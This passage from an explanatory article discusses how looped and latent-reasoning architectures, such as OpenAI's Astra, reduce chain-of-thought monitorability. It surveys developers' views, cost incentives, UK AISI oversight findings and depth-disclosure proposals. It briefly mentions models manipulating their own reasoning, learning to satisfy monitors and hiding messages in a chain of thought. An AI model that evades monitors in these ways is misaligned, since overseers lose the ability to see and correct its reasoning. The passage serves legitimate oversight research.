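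Pachocki blames other changes for the decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as saying that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those interactions. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training lets them do more without writing their reasoning out. Korbak adds that, over several generations, models have gained both more control over their chain of thought and more ability to work without one.

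Redwood Research suggests that greater depth contributed, but this is still a conjecture. It reasons that OpenAI's previous models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep.

Even with an exact figure, we wouldn't know how much the extra depth matters. If a network takes one step per layer, doubling its layers doubles the number of steps it can take. If it instead combines neighbouring stretches of its input, going from 12 layers to 24 can in principle increase the number of inputs it can combine from 4,096 to about 16.8 million. Real models fall far short of this limit, as the Qwen3 models did when they failed at four swaps, so doubling the depth could have a small or a large effect.

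*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for greater capability alone to explain, but changes in either training or architecture could account for it. The most direct test, which only OpenAI could run for Astra, would be to train versions of the model with and without loops and compare their monitorability at equal capability.

### What developers say about latent reasoning

Researchers at the leading developers mostly want to keep reasoning readable, but they disagree about how firmly to insist on it. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Korbak would like the leading companies to commit to never training a large recurrent model that people can't monitor. Another OpenAI researcher, Micah Carroll, wants developers to agree on shared limits for monitorability. Their colleague Joshua Achiam argues against making a readable chain of thought a principle, because he thinks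 it is too fragile for long-term safety to depend on.

OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The commentary criticises OpenAI for not specifying the limit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures to keep reasoning readable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher there, says he isn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but fears a gradual move towards many loops. Google DeepMind has released DiffusionGemma, whose vectors count as unreadable under Redwood Research's rule. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Most of these are statements by individual researchers, and none gives a numerical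 limit on depth.

### What readable steps cost

Developers have commercial reasons to let models reason in vectors. Each written token takes another pass through the model, which adds delay and expense. A developer who uses a smaller model that writes more also incurs the monitorability tax. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. The saving depends on what the looped model replaces, such as a larger model or a long chain of thought, because running a looped block takes about as much computation as running the same number of separate layers.

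Hidden reasoning also protects trade secrets, because competitors can train their own models on reasoning they can read. Kahn notes that American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying their models' reasoning this way.

It's harder to say how much capability a company would lose by avoiding latent reasoning. In the public evidence so far, reasoning in vectors hasn't replaced written reasoning at scale, and Huginn gained far more from written steps than from extra loops. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much Astra's loops contributed to its capability.

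Competition could turn even a modest advantage into a problem. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Alex Mallen, who thinks that switching back to models that reason in language would then be very expensive. Carroll, however, thinks nobody wants a highly capable model that could do severe damage without anyone noticing. That gives companies a reason to cooperate, but a company that expects its rivals to develop the technique first may go ahead anyway.

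### Whether new tools could replace readable text

The case for restricting hidden depth would be much weaker if people could read vectors as reliably as text. The DiffusionGemma results offer some hope, at least for vectors made from familiar tokens. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal activations would match or beat those that read its chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that this might happen only because chains of thought had lost nearly all their value.

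Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations for the AISI report *Loss of Oversight* (2026). They found more than twenty ways today's oversight could get worse, and concluded that newer methods aren't ready to make up for the losses. In a summary of the report, Taylor notes that some companies have started using simple linear probes in their products, but that more advanced tools for reading a model's internals aren't mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

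The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. If it does, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear. Monitoring actions would still be possible and can catch obviously harmful ones, but it works less well when an action looks harmless and only the reasoning reveals its purpose.

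Taylor and colleagues recommend preparing for both outcomes. They say developers should keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and leave their most informative monitoring sources out of training so that models don't learn to satisfy them. Developers should also measure what models can do in a single forward pass and invest in tools for reading internal activations. This seems a sensible balance, because a developer can add loops later if the tools improve, but may struggle to go back after switching.

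### Disclosing depth before training

Redwood Research wants companies to track and disclose NLS depth. To protect trade secrets, a company could report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, provided it calculates both the same way. For example, it might say that a new model is 1.8 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B, without revealing how many layers the model or its loops contain.

The most important figure is the greatest depth a company uses in practice. This matters for looped models because users may be able to choose the number of loops after training, as they can with Huginn. Redwood Research also suggests that companies disclose when they train a shallow model on the outputs of a much deeper one. The shallow model might pick up skills it couldn't have learned on its own, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

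The dispute over Astra suggests that even a rough figure would help. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, first called the news about loops very bad if true. After Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth, Larsen called it only a minor increase. Outsiders still had to trust Pachocki's statement, so disclosure would work better if independent auditors could check the calculation. Larsen's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with detailed technical specifications.

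Developers could use depth to decide which architecture to train, then test the finished model's monitorability before they release it. A standard based on depth alone would miss models that learn to do more with the same layers, and monitorability tests alone would come too late to guide the choice of architecture.

### The designs and the four goals

The table compares the designs on the four goals of analysis. Most of the evidence comes from small or open models, so the entries may not hold for the largest ones.

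| Design | Explain one decision | Recover the algorithm | Detect misbehaviour | Prove a property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | Practical if the state is small or has a recognisable layout | Partly successful, as with the Sokoban planner | Little direct evidence | Possible for simple properties when someone finds an invariant |
| Smaller model with a long chain of thought | Readable reasons, but people misjudge which sentences mattered | The text doesn't show how the layers carry out each step | Best supported option at equal capability | People can check some written steps, but not the whole model |
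| Larger model that writes little | Short path to trace, with partial success on some prompts | Hard, because several routes can run in parallel | Less text to read and generally lower monitorability | Fixed number of layers, but very hard in the worst case |
| Looped transformer | Probes sometimes find intermediate results in order | Fewer weights to explain, but each loop can do a different job | Unread depth grows with the number of loops | One proof could cover every loop, but only with a suitable invariant |
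| Latent chain of thought | Tools can read some vectors, but their role is disputed | Shared weights help, but the state is hard to interpret | Weakest case, because long reasoning can stay hidden | No practical method for large models |
| Text diffusion with token-based vectors | Most snapshots are readable, but not how one leads to the next | No general method | About as good as an ordinary model in limited public tests | No practical method for large models |
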